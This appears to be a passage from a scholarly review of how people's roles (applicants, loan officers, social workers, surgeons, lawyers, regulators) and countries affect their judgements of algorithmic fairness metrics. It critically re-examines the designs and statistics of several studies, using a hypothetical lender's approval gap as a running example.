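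Participants knew that the decisions would not affect them, and a real refusal might have a larger effect. A more important limitation for fairness assessment is that they judged the system mainly by their own result and did not compare its treatment of different groups, choose a metric or set a threshold. An unfavourable decision clearly lowers people's ratings of a system, but the experiment does not show whether a refused applicant from B would reject a 12-point gap that an approved applicant from B would accept. Researchers could test this by using the same design and showing participants the approval rates of both groups.

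People who receive an unfavourable decision may still consider it fairer if it was made by AI rather than a human. *For Me or Against Me?*, by Choi and Chao, reports this result from six experiments with 2,794 participants in total. Choi and Chao attribute it to a perception of AI as unemotional. When the decision was favourable, it mattered less who had made it. A refused applicant might therefore rate a lender's model lower than an approved applicant would, and still consider it fairer than a loan officer. A study of personal stake has to specify whether it is asking if a model is fair or if it is fairer than a person.

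Reminding participants that AI can be biased reduced AI's advantage over humans. Most fairness assessments begin with some explanation of bias, so they may already include this reminder.

In the first study by Luo and colleagues, the potential decision subjects never learned how the model would rate them and had little personal stake in the decisions they judged. Their choices cannot show what people would choose straight after a refusal.

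### Loan officers and data scientists

*Towards Responsible AI* (Nakao, Strappelli and colleagues, 2022) provides the closest real counterpart to the lender's loan officer. It reports online workshops with six loan officers and six data scientists from one bank in Italy. Each group met twice for two hours, and in the first session it examined 1,000 real, anonymised loan applications with 26 features. The data scientists count as AI experts, so the study compares domain experts with AI experts, not two kinds of lay stakeholder.

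The loan officers agreed that group fairness mattered, but they spent more time on individuals. They wanted to know whether a person could afford the loan, and why two people who could both afford one should get different answers. The data scientists preferred group metrics. One of them asked how anyone could establish that two people were similar.

When the loan officers looked at approvals by nationality, one found the lower rate for foreigners "Nothing unusual", because nationals usually earn more. Knowledge of a field might lead someone to accept a gap in this way. But another officer, looking at the same data, remarked that the difference was not so small. The first officer drew on experience to give a plausible explanation, but didn't show that it was correct. An assessor can check it by comparing approval rates among nationals and foreigners with similar incomes.

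Nakao and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the two groups' needs were "surprisingly similar". In a follow-up, eight loan officers and nine data scientists individually tried a prototype, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how they rated its usefulness or their workload. The data scientists valued access to individual applications, although data scientists in the earlier workshops had rarely mentioned individual fairness.

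The group setting may explain part of the contrast in the workshops. All six loan officers took part in one conversation and all six data scientists in another, so an early remark in either session could have influenced everyone in it. For a comparison of roles, this is closer to two observations than to twelve. The prototype does not settle this, because the researchers gave loan officers a simpler version without the standard choice of metrics, so the loan officers could not have shown a preference for a different metric.

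### Parents and social workers

In *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, Cheng and colleagues (2021) gave social-work students and parents the same task. The system they studied resembled a tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that helps staff decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. Eight students, five of whom had experience as social workers, and four parents examined synthetic cases in video interviews of about 90 minutes. They also considered three approaches to fairness for each of five features, such as the child's age and the family's race.

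Participants supported equalized odds in 66.7% of their answers, demographic parity in 43.3% and leaving the feature out of the model in 41.7%. The researchers saw "no difference in patterns of responses" between social workers and parents. With only 12 participants, this is some evidence against a very large effect of role but hardly any against a moderate one. Two people in each role rejected equalized odds, so six of eight social workers and two of four parents supported it. Even if the split had been seven of eight (88%) against one of four (25%), Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, would have given a p-value of 0.07, above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

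For ethical reasons, the researchers also excluded parents who had dealt with the county's child welfare system, who were among the people with most at stake. The parents who took part could only imagine being investigated there. Interviewing the excluded parents might reveal a difference that this study could not.

Knowledge of the field was easier to see in people's reasons than in their choices. One participant with social-work experience opposed equal rates of high-risk ratings across age groups because fewer adults see children under school age, so older children might be reported more often without being abused more. A parent also opposed equal rates, but because they expected younger children to be at higher risk. A questionnaire that recorded only "no" would have missed this difference. It matters to someone fixing the model because the participant with social-work experience had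 identified a possible flaw in the data.

Most of the disagreement was between people in the same role. The 12 participants judged 14 pairs of cases and all agreed on only one pair. *EARN Fairness* (2024) likewise reports that 18 lay stakeholders could not agree on a type of metric, let alone a particular one. If people in the same role differ this much, a researcher who compares one applicant with one loan officer will almost always find a difference.

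### Surgeons and the public

A study of kidney transplants involved two roles without comparing them. In *Learning Social Fairness Preferences from Non-Expert Stakeholder Opinions in Kidney Placement*, Telukunta, Rao and colleagues (2024) studied a model that estimates the chance that a transplant will go ahead for a given kidney and patient. They analysed answers from 75 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid online studies. Participants saw ten donated kidneys, each with ten possible recipients, along with the model's predictions and the surgeons' decisions. They rated the model's fairness from 1 to 7, both overall and by age, gender and race.

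The researchers did not ask participants which metric they preferred. They inferred it, by looking for the mix of six metrics that best reproduced the ratings. If $\phi_l$ is the model's deviation from equality on metric $l$ and $\beta_l$ is the weight people give to that metric, the inferred judgement is

$$\psi = \sum_{l=1}^{6} \beta_l \phi_l, \qquad \sum_{l=1}^{6} \beta_l = 1$$

and a value of zero means fair. Accuracy equality, which requires the model to be right equally often in each group, received the largest weight for age (0.45), gender (0.48) and race (0.38). Equal opportunity received 0.007 for age and zero for the other two.

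Equal opportunity may have received little weight for reasons other than public indifference. Participants mostly considered the model fair, so the calculation tends to favour metrics on which the model did well, and it did badly on equal opportunity, with deviations of up to about 0.5. This cannot be the whole explanation, because calibration also showed no deviation and still got little weight for age and gender. Participants may also have had no chance to notice the problem, because equal opportunity concerns the patients who actually received a transplant, and each list of ten contained only one or two of them.

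The researchers used the surgeons' decisions to measure the model's accuracy but did not ask the surgeons to rate its fairness, so the study cannot compare their fairness judgements with those of the people who did rate it. Telukunta and Nadendla (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Fairness Evaluation Via Eliciting Disagreement Feedback From Non-expert Stakeholders*, suggest how surgeons' judgements might differ. They write that surgeons are wary of accepting kidneys for Black patients for genetic reasons, and that patients, donors and families may "misinterpret" this as discrimination.

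That word implies the surgeons are right. In the earlier paper, Telukunta and colleagues pointed out that the US score for kidney quality marked down kidneys from Black donors whether or not they carried the gene variant in question. A patient who objected to that score would have understood it correctly. Medical knowledge can establish how a gene affects a transplant, but whether race is an acceptable substitute for a genetic test is partly a moral question, on which surgeons have no special authority.

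Telukunta and Nadendla's method also illustrates why experts and lay people so often get different tasks. A patient usually cannot decide whether a kidney is medically suitable, so non-experts say only whether they agree with a decision. This is reasonable, but it makes their answers hard to compare with those of surgeons who make the decision themselves.

### Lawyers and community auditors

In *Legal Affiliates' Views on Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Kleanthous and Kasinidou (2025) reused questions from their earlier research on computer science students and recent graduates in a study of 150 law students and young legal professionals. Only 28.7% of the 150 worked in law, so the study is better evidence about legal training than about legal accountability.

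One scenario resembles the lender's problem. Two people, identical except for race and repayment rate, each want $50,000, and the lender has only $50,000. Participants considered an equal split the most just, a split in proportion to repayment rates ($31,818 and $18,181) the next most just, and giving everything to one person the least just. Only the proportional version gave a repayment rate, so this ranking may not show a preference for equality over merit. Of the 73 people who commented on the equal split, 29 asked for missing details, such as how reliably each applicant repaid.

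The lawyers most often defined algorithmic fairness as the absence of bias or discrimination, and tended to hold the company that owned or used an unfair system responsible. Software developers in the earlier research had mostly held their own teams responsible. This difference might reflect professional training, but the developers were talking about systems they had built, unlike the lawyers.

Kleanthous and Kasinidou conclude that legal affiliates' views differ from those in previous studies. Their design cannot show that legal training caused the difference, because the comparison group comes from a separate study. Of the 150 participants, 66 were from South Africa. White participants judged the equal split more negatively than Black participants did on all six measures, so a second sample of legal affiliates with the same training but a different ethnic mix could have given different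 answers.

Barysė and Sarel (2024) found that the public regards algorithmic decisions in court as less fair than judges do. This suggests that general attitudes to algorithms differ by role, but someone who trusts algorithms more could still demand a stricter threshold for fairness.

In *Beyond Bias Detection*, Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) studied members of the public as community auditors, people without technical training who examine a system for possible harm. The 110 participants, recruited through Prolific, each evaluated up to three of 13 public-sector systems. On a five-point scale, they rated a mistake in detecting immigration fraud as riskier (4.33) than one in optimising renewable energy (3.20). Differences between systems accounted for about 11% of the variation in ratings, and stable differences between individuals for about 37%, because some people saw more risk whichever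 system they were rating. Researchers who recruit ten auditors and ten officials could easily mistake a few such people in one group for an effect of role.

The training could also have influenced the answers. Before they started, participants watched a video on AI bias and read sample answers by Eric, a fictional social worker who helps people with insecure housing. This made a difficult task easier, but it also showed everyone how someone in one role might reason. Jackson and colleagues report that participants' risk ratings matched expert assessments of harm, but the experts were the research team, so the result does not show that the public would agree with social workers, benefits officers or police.

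### Hardly anyone has asked officials

None of these studies asked policymakers to choose a fairness metric or set a threshold. Nakao and colleagues wrote in 2022 that they did not know how regulators would investigate fairness in lending, and there is still very little evidence on this. Officials are hard to recruit, and researchers sometimes construct the regulator's point of view themselves.

*First-See-Then-Design* (2026) does this mathematically. It represents the benefit or harm of a decision $d$ to a person with true outcome $y$ as a utility, $u(y,d)$, and has a regulator judge a system by how these utilities are spread across groups. The average for group $s$ is

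$$U_s = \sum_{y,d} P(Y=y, D=d \mid s)\,u(y,d)$$

Suppose a loan is worth +1 to a borrower who repays it and −1 to one who defaults, and a refusal is worth 0. Group A then scores (48 − 8)/100 = 0.40, and group B scores (32 − 12)/100 = 0.20. Now suppose the regulator orders the lender to close the approval gap by making 12 more loans in B. If the lender picks 12 refused applicants at random, about ten of them will default and B's score will fall to about 0.11. If its 12 picks include all eight who would repay, the score will rise to 0.24. A regulator who looks only at approval rates would be equally satisfied with both results, but one who looks at borrowers' welfare would prefer the second and might well oppose the first.

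The numbers depend on the utilities, which may differ between groups. *First-See-Then-Design* notes that the same decision may do less harm to someone with more resources or support. A refusal might only inconvenience a person with savings but be disastrous for someone without them. The model shows what a regulator would have to decide, but researchers would need to ask regulators for their answers. They could show officials the three versions of the lender (the current one, the random approvals and the perfect selection) and ask them to rank the results.

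### When the role is not the reason

People do not take up roles at random. Regulators are likely to be older, better educated and better paid than the average loan applicant, and any of these differences could affect their judgement. Suppose that 70% of people over 45 and 40% of younger people accept the 12-point gap, whatever their role. If 80% of the regulators in a study and 20% of the applicants are over 45, then 64% of the regulators and 46% of the applicants will accept it. Age alone will have produced the 18-point difference between the roles.

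In the existing samples, role is confounded with other characteristics, such as age. In the first workshops by Nakao and colleagues, the loan officers had a mean age of 36.5 and the data scientists 29.7, and five of the six officers were men. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, all eight social-work students were under 35 and three of the four parents were over 44. Such confounds can create an apparent role difference, or hide a real one if age and role push in opposite directions. Cheng and colleagues found no difference between the parents and the social-work students, but age may have hidden one.

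Adjusting for background can remove part of the effect that researchers want to study. High pay comes with being a senior official, and a refused loan hurts more when the applicant's income is low, so comparing only officials and applicants with equal incomes removes some of their personal stake. Whether to adjust depends on the question. An organisation deciding whether to consult regulators needs to know if regulators, as they are, would judge differently, but a psychologist who wants to know whether the job itself changes people's judgement needs to hold background constant.

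Training raises a similar difficulty, because people who choose social work may already care more about vulnerable families before their course begins. Following the same students from the start of their course into the job would help to separate the views they arrived with from those the profession taught them. Kleanthous and Kasinidou found a few differences between undergraduate and postgraduate law students, but the two groups were made up of different people. The researchers also made 30 comparisons, so one or two would probably have appeared significant by chance.

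### Three designs for isolating a role effect

Researchers can recruit people who actually hold the roles, as Nakao and Cheng did. Only this design includes a loan officer's years of experience or a regulator's fear of losing a case in court. If each sample is large enough and reasonably typical, the design can show that regulators and applicants judge a system differently, but not why, because the groups differ in stake, knowledge, accountability, familiar cases and personal background all at once.

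A second option is to assign roles to ordinary participants. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, education, income and everything else, so any difference between their judgements must come from what the researchers assigned. This works well for personal stake, as the German experiment shows, and would work equally well for the cases participants see. For example, half of them could see only the loans the lender approved, while the other half saw all 200 applications.

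The approach works less well for accountability, because participants who justify a threshold to a panel do not risk their careers. It works worst for knowledge, because a briefing sheet can pass on facts about credit histories but not what someone learns from ten years of interviewing borrowers. If researchers merely tell people to "judge this as a regulator would", they will learn what the public thinks regulators are like.

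In the third design, researchers give real applicants, loan officers and regulators the same cases, questions and explanations, and match them on characteristics such as age, education and income. Any disagreement is then between similar people in different roles, and cannot be due to differences in their tasks or the information they were given. This is stronger evidence than a simple comparison, but it does not prove that the role caused the disagreement, because researchers cannot match people on values or temperament that the study did not measure.

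Showing everyone identical cases also prevents a study from detecting one of the four explanations for disagreement, that people in different roles see different outcomes. If loan officers and applicants usually disagree because officers see defaults while applicants see refusals, they may agree fully once both see the same 200 records. A researcher who used only this design would then report that role makes no difference, and a bank that relied on the result would be unprepared for later complaints.

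Combining the designs avoids this. A study could recruit real loan officers and real applicants, then randomly assign people within each role to see either only approved loans or all 200 records. If officers and applicants disagree when they see different records but agree when they see the same ones, the difference in records explains the disagreement. If they still disagree over the same records, the researchers can give half of the applicants the officers' background information and see whether the disagreement shrinks. They could vary personal stake in the same way, by telling some people in each role that the model would have refused them, as long as they reveal the truth afterwards.

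Such a study needs many more participants than any of the comparisons above, and matching makes them even harder to recruit. A 28-year-old regulator on a low salary would match many loan applicants well but would represent very few regulators.

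## How cultural setting can change the judgement

Suppose the lender shows its approval rates, 56% for group A and 44% for group B, to loan applicants in Paris, Tokyo and Mumbai. If they disagree about whether the gap is unfair, their role cannot be the reason, because they are all applicants. They may have grown up with different norms about sharing, think of different groups as disadvantaged, live under different laws, or have different reasons to trust a bank. There is good evidence that some of these factors vary between societies, but much less that they change how people judge an AI system.

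### Norms for sharing things out

People often share things by equality, merit or need, and each norm leads to a different check of the lender's model. Someone who judges by equality will look at each group's approval rate or the number of loans it gets. Someone who judges by merit may compare only applicants who would repay, using the metric called equal opportunity, and will find nothing wrong. Someone who judges by need will want to know who would suffer most from a refusal, which no standard metric measures.

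For this lender, equal numbers of approvals and equal approval rates are equivalent because each group has 100 applicants. They differ when one group is smaller. If B had only 50 applicants, 20 of them creditworthy, and the model's error rates stayed the same, it would approve 56 people in A and 22 in B. To equalise the numbers without changing the total, the lender would have to approve 39 in each group, or 39% of A and 78% of B. At least 19 of the 39 loans in B would then go to people who will not repay. Equal numbers would require a much larger change to the lender's decisions than equal rates would.

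Norms of sharing vary between societies. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Henrich and colleagues had people in 15 small-scale societies play it, and average offers ranged from about a quarter of the sum to more than half. Offers tended to be higher in societies where people traded more in markets and cooperated more outside the family, while a player's age, sex or wealth explained little of the variation. Bank customers in Paris, Tokyo and Mumbai all live in market economies, so they may differ less than these societies did.

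Blake and colleagues' experiments with children in seven countries are more directly relevant to the lender's case. An applicant from A who dislikes getting more than others would object to the 12-point gap even though it favours A, but one who only dislikes getting less would not. Sambasivan and colleagues, in *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (2021), summarise the result as showing that children in the West more often developed an aversion to getting more. But the aversion appeared in Canada, the United States and Uganda, and not in India, Mexico, Peru or Senegal, so Uganda doesn't fit a simple division between the West and the rest.

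### Whose disadvantage, and under which law

People who share a norm may still apply it to different groups. Sambasivan and colleagues point to B. R. Ambedkar, who led the drafting of India's constitution and argued for giving priority to people disadvantaged by the caste system. India reserves some public jobs and university places for members of historically excluded castes and tribes. An Indian applicant who learned that A and B were castes might therefore expect the lender to do more than keep its error rates equal, but might not expect this if A and B were age groups. Researchers could test this by showing the same people the same figures with different group labels.

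The German Credit dataset has no feature for caste, so a participant in Mumbai using the software from Luo and colleagues' first study could not have ticked caste. A researcher who counted the ticks might conclude that Indians care about the same features as Europeans. The model could still disadvantage applicants from a particular caste through their address or occupation.

Identical materials can also mean different things in different places. *Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness* (Nakao, Stumpf and colleagues, 2021) describes workshops with 12 people in the United States, Britain and Japan, using four fictitious loan applications. The researchers included one applicant whom the system rejected partly to see whether participants would suspect bias against a minority. She was called Sadia Mohammed in the American and British workshops and Chihe Pak, with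 a Korean surname, in the Japanese one. If she had been called Sadia Mohammed in Japan too, participants there might not have thought of the same kind of bias. The researchers found no cultural differences in what participants wanted from the software that affected its design, but with three to five people in each country, they could have found only very large differences.

Law affects which gaps people can see. French law restricts the collection of data on race and ethnicity, so *Public Perceptions of Fairness Metrics Across Borders* (Sasaki, Tokuno and colleagues, 2024), a survey in four countries, left its question about ethnicity out of the French version. A French lender without such data cannot calculate an approval gap between ethnic groups. If a French participant leaves ethnicity off a list of features to check, the ticked boxes alone would not show whether they are following the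 law, have never seen such a statistic, or think it wrong to sort people by ethnicity for any purpose.

### Trust, and having no alternative

Whether people assume there is a good reason for a gap or see it as proof of bias may depend on how much they trust the institution responsible. In Britain and Japan, people who trust their government more are also more willing to accept AI in public administration. This finding concerns acceptance, though, not how strict a fairness threshold people would set for a system.

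People can also accept a system for reasons that have little to do with trust. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (Rasel, Amlan and colleagues, 2025) describes research with 29 financially stressed users of instant-loan platforms in India. Users with few other ways to borrow often accepted intrusive data collection and opaque decisions. If the lender asked these users whether its model was acceptable, many might say yes because they needed the loan. A researcher who compared them with customers in a country with cheap, plentiful credit could mistake a difference in bargaining power for a difference in values. Asking "Would you still use it if another lender offered the same terms?" would help to separate the two.

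### One survey in four countries

Few researchers have asked people in several countries the same fairness questions, and separate national studies are hard to compare because their tasks differ too. In an American experiment from 2018 that Biały and colleagues describe, people considered algorithms and human managers about equally fair at scheduling work, but algorithms less fair at hiring. Studies of fairness metrics have the same problem. According to Sasaki and colleagues, 100 people, apparently in the United States, mostly chose demographic parity for predicting crime and skin cancer, while 258 people, apparently in Germany, favoured equalized odds for recruitment. The difference could just as well be due to the tasks as to the countries.

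Sasaki and colleagues avoided this by using the same scenarios everywhere. A marketing company recruited 1,000 of its registered users in each of China, France, Japan and the United States, in proportion to each country's population by age and gender. The questionnaire took about 30 minutes and was available in Chinese, French, Japanese and English. It explained four metrics under plain names:

| Name in the questionnaire | Metric | What must be equal between the groups |
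|---|---|---|
| Equal number | Quantitative parity | Number of people selected |
| Equal ratio | Demographic parity | Share of all candidates selected |
| Equal probability for qualified candidates | Equal opportunity | Share of qualified candidates selected |
| Equal probability for qualified/unqualified candidates | Equalized odds | Share of qualified and share of unqualified candidates selected |

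Participants then read three scenarios. In the first, a recruiter hires salespeople from a pool with far more men than women, and men have sold more on average in the past. In the second, a teacher wants to reward outstanding art that students made without help, but some students have artist parents who may have helped them. In the third, a manager gives mid-year awards to sales staff, most of whom are men, although the women have had higher sales. For each scenario, participants rated how much they agreed with each metric on a seven-point scale and then chose one metric or "a different rule".

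The researchers analysed only people who had passed a comprehension test, which left 1,532 of the 4,000. They have published more than one version of the results, and the leading choice in China differs between them:

| | China | France | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed, out of 1,000 | 512 | 240 | 496 | 284 |
| Leading choice, earlier version | Equalized odds | Equal number | Equal opportunity | Equal opportunity |
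| Leading choice, revised version (2025) | Equal opportunity in most scenarios | Equal number | Equal opportunity | Equal opportunity |
| Chose the same option in all three scenarios | 39.5% | 34.6% | 40.1% | 30.3% |

The differences between countries are far too large to be sampling error. The p-value for hiring is about 3 × 10⁻³⁷, and those for the other two scenarios are similarly small. Country was also more strongly related to people's choices than gender or religion. Within each country, followers of the main religion chose much the same metrics as people with no religion, but followers of the same religion in different countries chose differently.

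Still, no metric won a majority in any country, including equal numbers in France and equal opportunity in Japan. Individuals were also only moderately consistent. Between 30% and 40% chose the same option all three times, far more than the 4% expected from random picks among five options, but most people changed their choice between scenarios. Nationality alone is therefore a weak predictor of which metric an applicant would choose.

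The Japanese and American answers were similar, and the French and American answers differed, although the researchers had assumed that China would resemble Japan and that France would resemble the United States. Sambasivan and colleagues cite research that contrasts collectivist, hierarchical societies in the East with individualist, egalitarian ones in the West, but that contrast would not have predicted this result.

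The answers provide limited evidence about AI for two reasons. A recruiter, a teacher and a manager make the decisions in the scenarios, and no AI system appears. Participants also neither chose which features to check nor set a threshold, so the survey covers only one of the three decisions in a fairness assessment.

### How many people understood the options?

Each of the four metrics came with two four-option comprehension questions. Only 24% of the French respondents and 28% of the Americans passed, compared with about half of the Chinese and Japanese. Sasaki and colleagues found that people with low scores chose equal numbers more often, so the French preference for equal numbers may come from people who did not understand the alternatives.

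How serious this is depends on the pass mark, which the researchers describe inconsistently. It is five correct answers out of eight in the revised version and four in the earlier version, yet the counts are the same in three countries and differ by one person in France (240 and 241). The two descriptions can hardly both be right. Someone who guesses every answer has a 9% chance of getting exactly four right, so if hundreds of French respondents were guessing, raising the mark from four to five should have excluded dozens of them. Elsewhere in the revised version, the researchers class people with six or more correct answers as high scorers and say that the analysis focuses on them.

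A simple model shows what is at stake. Assume that everyone either understood all four metrics and passed, or guessed every answer. If a share $r$ of respondents passed, and a guesser passes with probability $g$, then the share of guessers among those who passed is

$$\frac{g\,(1-r)}{r\,(1-g)}$$

| Pass mark | Chance that a guesser passes | Guessers in China | in France | in Japan | in the United States |
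|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 8 | 11.4% | 12% | 40% | 13% | 32% |
| 5 of 8 | 2.7% | 3% | 9% | 3% | 7% |
| 6 of 8 | 0.4% | under 1% | 1% | under 1% | 1% |

If every guesser chose equal numbers, the first option on each printed list, guessing alone could make this choice 28 percentage points more popular in France than in China with a pass mark of four. A pass mark of five would reduce this possible gap to about six points.

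The comparison with the United States is more informative because the American pass rate was almost as low as the French one, so guessers should be about as common in both samples. Yet the Americans mostly chose equal opportunity. Even with the lowest pass mark, guessing could explain only about eight points of the difference. The Japanese passed far more often than the Americans and still chose similar metrics. Poor understanding may exaggerate the French preference, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

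The model probably understates the problem in one respect, because many people understand some metrics and not others. Someone who understood only equal numbers would get two questions right and guess the other six. That person has a 17% chance of getting at least five right, and good reason to choose the one rule they understood. Someone who understood only equal numbers and equal ratios has a 68% chance. Passing the test does not show that a person understood equal opportunity or equalized odds. A stricter rule would require at least one correct answer for every metric, though a guesser would still have a one in four chance of getting any particular question right.

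The wording may also have misled people who were paying attention. In the English questionnaire printed with the revised version, the explanation of "equal ratio" repeats the explanation of "equal number" almost word for word, including the example of 100 men and 100 women. The worked example (15 people chosen from 35, and 30 from 70) and the two test questions on equal ratios are correct, so anyone who believed the explanation would have got both questions wrong. One of the questions on equalized odds describes "unqualified persons" chosen from among qualified ones. In the art scenario, the option labelled "equal number" mentions the ratio between the groups. The published appendix gives the questionnaire only in English, so it does not show whether participants saw these mistakes or whether the versions in the other three languages contained them. If the mistakes were only in the English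 version, they would have affected only the American sample and could by themselves have created a difference between countries.

Filtering by test score also changed who was compared. The marketing company had matched the original 4,000 people to each country's age and gender profile, but the analysis compares about the top half of the Chinese sample with the top quarter of the French one. Education is also hard to rule out as an explanation. In China, 69% of the original respondents had at least a bachelor's degree, well above the national figure, and Sasaki and colleagues found that people with degrees often chose equal opportunity. The published table doesn't help adjust for this because it reports that 69 of 44 French respondents with some post-secondary education passed, which is impossible.

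The smaller comparisons also need careful reading. The charts in the revised version give one asterisk to any p-value below 0.5, when the usual cut-off is 0.05, so a difference marked this way may be consistent with chance. The researchers report that white respondents in China and Japan often chose equal numbers, but only 17 of these respondents had passed the test.

### Explaining the French answers

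Sasaki and colleagues suggest that French universalism, the idea that all citizens are equal members of the state, may explain the preference for equal numbers, but they did not ask whether respondents held this view. Universalism could also lead to the opposite answer, since someone who believes the state should not divide citizens into groups might object to a rule that counts winners by group.

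Familiarity with a law is at least as plausible an explanation as a belief in universal equality. Since 2000, French law has required parties to put forward equal numbers of men and women in many elections, so French respondents may have recognised equal numbers as a normal public rule. If so, the preference should be stronger for hiring and employee awards, which involve men and women, than for the art project, which involves the children of artists. A belief in universal equality should produce a similar preference in all three. Researchers with access to the individual answers could check this.

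On the seven-point scale, respondents in China, Japan and the United States disagreed slightly more with equal numbers than with the other metrics, while French respondents rated all four about the same. The French respondents may have considered all four reasonable, in which case their single choice reflects only a weak preference, or they may have been unable to tell the metrics apart. People from different countries may also use rating scales differently, which is a question of measurement invariance. Respondents in the four countries also differed significantly in how realistic they considered the scenarios.

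### Country scores and individual people

Nakao and colleagues instead started with a theory of how cultures differ and looked for its effects on judgements of a loan model. Unlike the workshops with Italian loan officers, their online study involved no domain experts. They analysed data from 388 people recruited through Prolific, of whom 345 were in Europe, 18 in Latin America, 11 in North America, ten in Africa, two in Asia and two in the Middle East. About 77% had some programming experience or were familiar with AI or statistics, so not all were lay stakeholders.

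The researchers trained a logistic regression on real loan decisions and showed participants its decisions on 300 applicants. The model approved foreigners at 0.718 times the rate for citizens, which fails the four-fifths rule. Participants explored the decisions for 20 minutes and could mark any of them as fair or unfair. On average, they marked 27.8 as fair and 6.8 as unfair.

The theory came from Geert Hofstede, who began by surveying employees of the computer company IBM around the world in the 1970s. His framework gives each country a score on six dimensions:

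- power distance: how far less powerful people accept inequality of power;
- individualism: how loosely people are tied to groups;
- masculinity: how competitive and assertive a society is;
- uncertainty avoidance: how uncomfortable it is with ambiguity;
- long-term orientation: how willing it is to adapt its traditions for the future (Nakao and colleagues print the opposite);
- indulgence: how freely people may enjoy themselves.

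Nakao and colleagues gave each participant the scores of their country, usually the one they lived in, and divided people into a high and a low group on each dimension. A participant from the UK, which scores 35 on power distance, joined the low group because the average across countries is 59.33. The researchers then compared the high and low groups on three measures: how many decisions participants marked as fair, how many they marked as unfair, and the unfair ones as a share of all they marked. Six dimensions and three measures make 18 tests, and five gave p-values below 0.05:

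| Dimension | Measure | Mean, high group | Mean, low group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculinity | Marked fair | 26.30 | 31.07 | 0.023 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | Marked unfair | 7.37 | 4.54 | below 0.001 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | Unfair share | 0.219 | 0.166 | 0.014 |
| Indulgence | Marked unfair | 5.50 | 7.36 | 0.002 |
| Indulgence | Unfair share | 0.178 | 0.221 | 0.011 |

With 18 tests, about one p-value should fall below 0.05 by chance. A Bonferroni correction allows for this by dividing 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives a cut-off of 0.0028. Only the two results for the number of decisions marked unfair fall below this cut-off. But participants from countries with high uncertainty avoidance also marked more decisions as *fair* (28.99 against 23.33, not a significant difference), so they may have marked more decisions overall. The share of decisions marked unfair takes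 this into account, and neither of its two results meets the corrected cut-off.

The results for uncertainty avoidance and indulgence may be a single finding. Portugal, for example, scores high on uncertainty avoidance and low on indulgence, and Sweden is the reverse. If much of the sample came from countries like these, the two dimensions divided participants into nearly the same groups. When the researchers rebuilt the model using each group's suggested changes, the ratio between foreigners' and citizens' approval rates rose to 0.888 for both the high uncertainty avoidance group and the low indulgence group, which would be surprising if the two groups had few members in common.

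The p-value of 0.013 from an overall test of the number of decisions marked unfair cannot be interpreted in the usual way as support for the result, because each participant appears to have been counted six times. The Kruskal–Wallis test assumes that each person belongs to only one group, but the published p-value fits a comparison of 12 groups, one high and one low for each of the six dimensions.

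A more basic difficulty is that everyone from Portugal has the same uncertainty avoidance score. Suppose a study has 97 participants from each of four countries, two with high scores and two with low ones. The 388 participants have only four scores between them. Anything else that distinguishes the first two countries from the others could explain the result. Calculating a p-value as if there were 388 independent pieces of evidence about uncertainty avoidance makes the evidence look much stronger than it is.

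Country scores also can't describe individuals, and Hofstede himself warned against using his survey questions to give individuals scores. A relationship between countries can even be the reverse of the relationship between people. Imagine two countries, each with cautious people who dislike uncertainty and relaxed people who do not mind it:

| | Share who are cautious | Decisions a cautious person marks unfair | Decisions a relaxed person marks unfair | Country average |
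|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country with high uncertainty avoidance | 80% | 7 | 9 | 7.4 |
| Country with low uncertainty avoidance | 20% | 3 | 5 | 4.6 |

The more cautious country marks more decisions as unfair, and the averages are close to those Nakao and colleagues found. But within each country, the more cautious people mark fewer decisions as unfair. Something else about the first country, such as recent news about biased banks, raises the number that everyone there marks. A bank that used the country averages to predict that cautious customers would complain more would be wrong in both countries.

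Critics have also objected that Hofstede surveyed a narrow group of people with unsound methods, and that nations contain many cultures while some cultures cross borders. He replied that other researchers had confirmed the dimensions with different methods and much larger samples. He accepted that nations are not the best units for studying culture, but said that they are usually the only ones available and that the dimensions should be judged by how well they explain and predict behaviour. By that standard, this study gives the dimensions weak support. Nakao and colleagues acknowledge that they lack the data to confirm a difference between, for example, Portuguese and Swedish people, and that a more geographically diverse sample would make the results more valid.

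### Bangladesh, and a survey of ethical principles

Work from other countries could fill some of these gaps, but not all of it has produced results. Rasel and colleagues designed a questionnaire for people in Bangladesh about ride-sharing, beauty filters, targeted advertising, educational recommendations and AI assistants. They aimed to recruit 450 to 500 people, at least a quarter of them from rural areas. They offered the questions in Bangla and English side by side, with paper forms and spoken help for people who had difficulty reading. These methods could help other researchers include people who are not graduates or lack good internet connections.

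The paper's abstract and conclusion refer to findings, but the paper gives no figures, and the researchers were still collecting data in August 2025. It is also unclear whom the results will describe, because the abstract mentions university students while the recruitment plan includes homemakers and informal workers. The answers will show what some Bangladeshis think about these five services, which do not include lending. Showing that they think differently from people elsewhere would require asking the same questions in another country.

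*The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (Carroll, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared the preferences of 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia. It used a discrete choice experiment, in which participants choose between options that combine different properties and researchers infer how much each property matters to them. The properties were 11 ethical principles for AI, including fairness, privacy and transparency, and the options concerned medical, financial and educational uses. Participants generally gave priority to privacy, justice and fairness, and transparency, but their preferences differed significantly between countries and between uses.

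This supports the claim that people's priorities for AI differ by country, using another method and two countries that Sasaki and colleagues did not include. But it concerns how much people value fairness compared with other principles, and two people who value it equally could still choose different fairness metrics. Carroll and colleagues also sorted participants by their patterns of choice instead of by country and found four groups. The largest, with 47% of participants, had no particular preference for any principle except responsibility. A national average that mixes these people with others who care strongly about fairness may describe neither group.

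### From a country difference to a cultural cause

Researchers have found that people in different countries answer some questions about fairness differently, but have not shown that culture is the reason. France differs from China, Japan and the United States in its laws on ethnic data, its election rules, its language and its political history. With only four countries, each of these differences could explain the results equally well. The companies that recruit respondents may also reach different kinds of people in each country, in ways that quotas for age and gender do not correct.

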